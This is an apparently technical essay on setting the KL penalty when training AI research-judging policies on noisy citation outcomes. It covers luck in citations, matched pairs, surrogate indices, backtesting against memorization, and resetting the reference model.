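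Who cites a paper early also matters. In *Understanding the Impact of Early Citers on Long-Term Scientific Impact* (2017), papers whose early citers were influential tended to receive fewer citations later, so two papers with the same early count can end up with different totals. According to *Revisiting the scientometric conceptualization of impact and its measurement* (2018), researchers haven't settled whether peer review or early citations predict long-term impact better. A trainer can use both in a regression.

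### Luck in a single outcome

Even a paper's final citation count depends partly on luck, such as whether a rival group published first or the topic suddenly became popular. Each paper has only one history, so the error from luck is fixed, and a policy trained on these counts will learn to prefer whatever the lucky papers had in common.

*Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) estimates this luck from the careers of 1.2 million scientists. It models a paper's citations over ten years as the product of a stable factor for the author and a random factor for the paper. On a log scale, the random factor's share of the variance ranges from 52% in theoretical computer science to 56% in astronomy. If the random factor is all luck and the stable factor is the true reward, the ratio of error variance to true variance, τ²/σ², is about 1.1 to 1.2.

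The true ratio could be lower, because an author's ideas differ in quality and so part of the random factor is not luck. It could also be higher, because the stable factor may include reputation as well as ability. Simkin (2020), in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, found that the stable factor correlates only 0.19 with winning a Nobel Prize and suggests that it reflects skill at marketing. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) notes that the model works equally well if the factor reflects education or institution.

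### Matched pairs and ranks

Citation counts are roughly log-normal, with a heavy tail. If the reward is the raw count, a KL penalty can therefore fail at any β. Bounding the reward prevents this. A paper with 10,000 citations and a paper with 200 from the same field and year differ by 9,800 in raw count, by 1.7 in base-10 logarithm, and by one place in rank within the pair.

Matching by field and date also removes differences unrelated to the idea. Tong and colleagues ran a stricter test on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same faculty member. Training still improved their judge on these pairs, which suggests that it hadn't simply learned to recognize well-known authors or institutions.

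The drawback of comparing ideas in pairs is that it ignores the size of the gap between their scores. A win by 10,000 to 200 counts the same as a win by 60 to 50, so the policy learns to avoid weak ideas more than to find exceptional ones. Mule and colleagues grouped their pairs by whether the benchmark scores differed by about one, two or three standard deviations. They used the groups to grade difficulty, but a trainer could also give larger rewards for wider gaps, up to a cap.

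Even perfect matching doesn't remove luck. If τ²/σ² is 4, the better of two randomly chosen ideas gets the better outcome only 65% of the time. Tong and colleagues' judge scored 82.7%, partly because its main test left out close pairs. The rest of the gap suggests either that luck explains less of the variation in citations than a ratio of 4 implies, or that the judge predicts things that attract citations without adding value, such as fashionable topics.

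### A schedule for β

A single outcome can't be measured again, but several groups sometimes test much the same idea. If n comparable outcomes are known and their luck is independent, the error variance of their average is τ²/n. Putting this into the formula for the best coefficient gives

```
β* = c · ( 1 + τ² / (n·σ²) )
```

As before, c is the harm done by each nat of drift. Columns two to four of the table use τ²/σ² = 4, an illustrative ratio that is more cautious than the estimate from scientists' careers.

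| Outcomes resolved (n) | β* | Share of the KL budget for perfect outcomes | Chance that the better of two ideas has the better average | β* if τ²/σ² = 1.2 | β* if τ²/σ² = 4 and a quarter of the luck is shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5c | 20% | 65% | 2.2c | 5c |
| 4 | 2c | 50% | 75% | 1.3c | 2.75c |
| 16 | 1.25c | 80% | 85% | 1.08c | 2.19c |
| 64 | 1.06c | 94% | 92% | 1.02c | 2.05c |

With the earlier illustrative values c = 0.5 and σ = 1, the best KL distance is 0.4 nats after one outcome, 1 nat after four, and 1.6 nats after sixteen. It never exceeds 2 nats.

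Going from one outcome to four removes three-quarters of the extra penalty strength needed because of luck, so even a trainer who is unsure of the ratio can learn a lot from the first few outcomes.

The formula fails if comparable ideas share their luck. A boom in one field improves the outcomes of every paper in it, and waiting for more papers from that field doesn't average out the effect. If a quarter of the luck is shared, β* never falls below 2c, as the last column shows. Outcomes from different fields and years are therefore more informative than the same number from one field in one year.

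The schedule also depends on counting n correctly. If one paper appears in ten pairs, any luck in its result affects all ten, so n should be the number of papers, not pairs. Papers that test only loosely similar ideas should count for less than one outcome each, because their results differ partly because the ideas differ.

### Ideas that nobody pursued

Outcomes exist only for ideas that someone chose to work on. Cortes and Lawrence searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found 680. The others may have been retitled or abandoned. Ideas that nobody wrote up leave even less evidence.

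If the trainer drops ideas without outcomes from the data, the reward model has to extrapolate to score them, and the policy may move toward the ones the reward model overrates. Scoring them zero instead teaches the policy to repeat the choices of past reviewers and funders.

For a kind of idea with no outcomes, n is 0 and β* is infinite, so the policy should treat it as the reference model does. The trainer can do this for individual ideas by giving them the average reward and leaving the rest of the reward unchanged. The policy will then neither favour nor avoid unexplored ideas, but it won't learn anything about them.

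### Before any outcome resolves

A new project starts with n = 0 for everything. Until outcomes arrive, the trainer can justify moving the policy only with a faster measure that predicts them. In economics, Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues proposed the surrogate index for this purpose in 2019. It combines several early measurements into one prediction of a late outcome, using past cases in which both are known.

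For the method to give the right answer, the intervention must affect the late outcome only through the early measurements, and the link between early and late results must be the same in the new cases as in the old ones. For research, the index could combine review scores, first-year citations, replications and benchmark results. Abramo and colleagues' regression is a simple version of such an index, with two early measurements.

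Training a policy puts both conditions at risk. Suppose papers with fashionable titles attract early citations but not later ones. The index would be accurate on past papers, where such titles are only moderately common, and wrong on the ideas of a policy that has learned to write such titles. Teams that run many online experiments reduce a similar risk by using past experiments to find short-term metrics that moved in the same direction as the long-term outcome when they changed something. This is a stricter test than a correlation across individual users. A research trainer could check the index against past funding decisions or earlier versions of the policy.

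A rough calculation shows how much of the KL budget a surrogate measure can justify using. Suppose a nine-year citation count has a reliability of 0.2, as in the first row of the schedule. First-year citations explain 46% of its variance. If they carry information about the idea's value only through the later count, their reliability is 0.2 × 0.46, or about 0.09, so the trainer can use about 9% of the KL budget instead of 20%. But averaging first-year counts over several papers reduces the noise, and sixteen of them would justify about 62% of the budget, more than one nine-year count or even four.

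When errors are independent, many early results can be worth more than a few late ones. The percentages are only illustrative, because the 46% comes from chemical engineering and the 0.2 is an assumption.

### What more data can add

The amount of data separately limits the useful KL budget. Under the logarithmic law that Aouad and colleagues derived, having ten times as many resolved pairs raises that budget by at most about 2.3 nats.

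For research, the count should be of distinct ideas, because the proof depends on how many responses appear in the comparisons. Mule and colleagues' training set has 10,619 pairs, which could involve up to 21,238 ideas, but it contains at most 2,893. The limit is therefore about 2 nats lower than it would be if no idea appeared twice. If, for illustration, 1% of past ideas are relevant to a new question, 2,893 ideas give a limit of 3.4 nats and ten times as many give 5.7.

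Both limits are above the 0.4 to 1.6 nats in the schedule's example. The trainer should follow the lowest limit, which in this example is the schedule's. Collecting more pairs about the same papers would not change it.

Research breaks two of the law's assumptions. Follow-up papers resemble each other, so the true values of ideas are not independent, and people choose which ideas to pursue partly by how promising they look. The limit also doesn't account for luck, because it is the same for exact and noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues kept the noisy labels in their experiments fixed, just as research outcomes are fixed, so the growth they measured already includes the effect of fixed label errors.

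### Fixing the reward scale

A trainer who wants to use the schedule should first choose a reward and freeze its scale. The reward could be the log of a paper's citations minus the average for its field and quarter, or the paper's win rate against matched papers. To freeze the scale, the trainer can calculate the reward's standard deviation once, before training, and divide by that same number in every run.

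Code that rescales the rewards whenever new outcomes arrive would apply part of the correction twice. When the reward always has a standard deviation of 1, the best coefficient is 2.2, 1.4 and 1.1 times its noise-free value at n = 1, 4 and 16, compared with 5, 2 and 1.25 times without rescaling. GRPO rescales rewards within each group of responses, so a group whose scores differ only by chance gets the same spread as one with real differences. The schedule therefore needs a version of GRPO without this rescaling.

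The nats in the schedule refer to the KL divergence over a judge's verdict, not its written reasoning. The trainer can estimate this divergence by sampling a few hundred verdicts from each model and comparing how often they pick each paper. The reasoning needs a separate limit, mainly to keep it readable.

### Backtesting β

The formula depends on c and on τ²/σ², both of which are hard to estimate. A backtest avoids estimating them by asking which β would have worked in the past:

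1. Choose a past date, such as the end of 2018, and collect the outcomes known on that date. Citation counts must be the counts as they stood then.
2. Train one policy at each of several values of β, such as 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the estimated c, with runs as long as the final one.
3. Score each policy on papers published after the date, using their outcomes today.
4. Repeat with other dates.

Several starting dates are necessary because a policy can score well from a single date by luck. For example, a policy trained on data up to 2018 might score well only because it happened to favour language models just before they became popular. A β that does reasonably well from every starting date is a safer choice than one that does best from a single date.

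With 1,000 test pairs and an accuracy near 80%, a backtest has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so it can't separate values of β whose accuracies differ by one point. The trainer should pick the largest β within one standard error of the best score, because an anchor that is too weak does more harm than one that is too strong. Where the single-peak theorem of Khalaf and colleagues holds, a backtest curve with several peaks probably reflects noise or too few pairs.

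A backtest can't evaluate a policy that proposes new ideas, because nobody has carried those ideas out. The trainer can instead backtest the judge that supplies the policy's reward, then give the policy a larger KL coefficient than the judge's.

### Keeping known results out of the backtest

A language model's recent training text may reveal which papers from 2019 became famous. If so, its backtest score partly reflects memorization. A weak anchor then looks safer than it is, because a policy that drifts toward memorized outcomes will appear to have good judgment.

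The cleanest guard is to score only papers that appeared after the model's release. Tong and colleagues did this and report that the gains persisted. Their results for different generations of models are also informative:

| Trained judge | Accuracy on papers through 2024 | Accuracy on 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 76.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 79.9% | 72.5% |
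| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 81.5% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 82.7% | 83.1% |

The Qwen2.5 models, released in 2024, lost 7 to 8 points on the newer papers, while the Qwen3 models, released in 2025, lost nothing. The Qwen3 training data can't have included the citation counts, which date from July 2026, but it may have included signs of which topics were gaining attention. A trainer who tests a new model on old papers could mistake the effect of such data for foresight.

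The drawback of recent papers is that they have only early citations. Mule and colleagues avoided waiting for citations by using benchmark scores, which are available when a paper appears, and built an additional test of 705 pairs from papers published in 2024 or later. For outcomes that take longer to appear, the trainer can run the backtest on an older model whose training data ends before the chosen date. That model will be weaker, so its best β may not suit the current one. If the two tests give different best values of β, the larger is safer.

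### Raising the KL target when a cohort resolves

Once training starts, the trainer can group ideas into cohorts by field and publication quarter, and raise the KL target only when a whole cohort has finished its waiting period. Three years is a reasonable wait for most fields, and five for mathematics.

The trainer should record the outcome of every paper in the cohort on a fixed date, including papers with no citations. If the trainer instead adds each paper when it reaches 50 citations, the data will contain only papers that succeeded quickly.

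The KL target should be a cap, not a distance the policy must reach. The trainer can take β from the schedule and stop the run early if the KL reaches the target.

Outcomes that take three years to resolve are useful even though developers replace their models every few months, because the trainer can use them with any new model. Each new model needs its own backtest and its own estimate of c, which take weeks. But evidence about the ideas the old policy picked doesn't transfer, because the new policy may pick different ones.

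### Resetting the reference

Resetting the reference model weakens the anchor to the original model, and when β changes between rounds, the inverses of the coefficients add up. Suppose a trainer uses 5c, 2c and 1.25c in three successive rounds and resets the reference after each one. In units of 1/c, the inverses sum to 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.5. If every round reaches its optimum on the same reward, the result matches a single run at c/1.5 ≈ 0.67c, which is a weaker anchor than even perfect outcomes would justify.

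The simplest way to avoid this is to retrain from the original reference model each time a cohort resolves, using all the outcomes so far and the new β, so that every outcome has equal weight. Resetting the reference instead leaves the luck of the first cohort in it, and later cohorts can only dilute that luck. If the trainer has to reset the reference, for example because long runs become unstable, coefficients of 5c, 3.3c and 3.3c keep the total in line with the schedule.

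A reset also means judging that the current policy is a better starting point than the original model. Only the outcomes of the policy's own picks can support that judgment, because the policy has already trained on earlier papers or on papers like them. The comparison takes many outcomes. If τ²/σ² is 4, even a perfect judge would win only 65% of matched pairs, and the trainer would need about 85 resolved pairs for an 80% chance of telling it apart from a coin flip. For a judge that wins 58% of the time, the trainer would need about 300.

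The policy's picks may also succeed because they receive money and attention, which would make the policy look more accurate than it is. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* cites a study in which researchers who narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much later funding as those who narrowly lost. To separate the policy's judgment from this effect, the funder can choose by lottery which ideas to support among those the policy ranks near the cutoff. Comparing the funded and unfunded ideas then measures how much the support itself contributes. The lottery will also produce outcomes for some ideas that would otherwise have had none.
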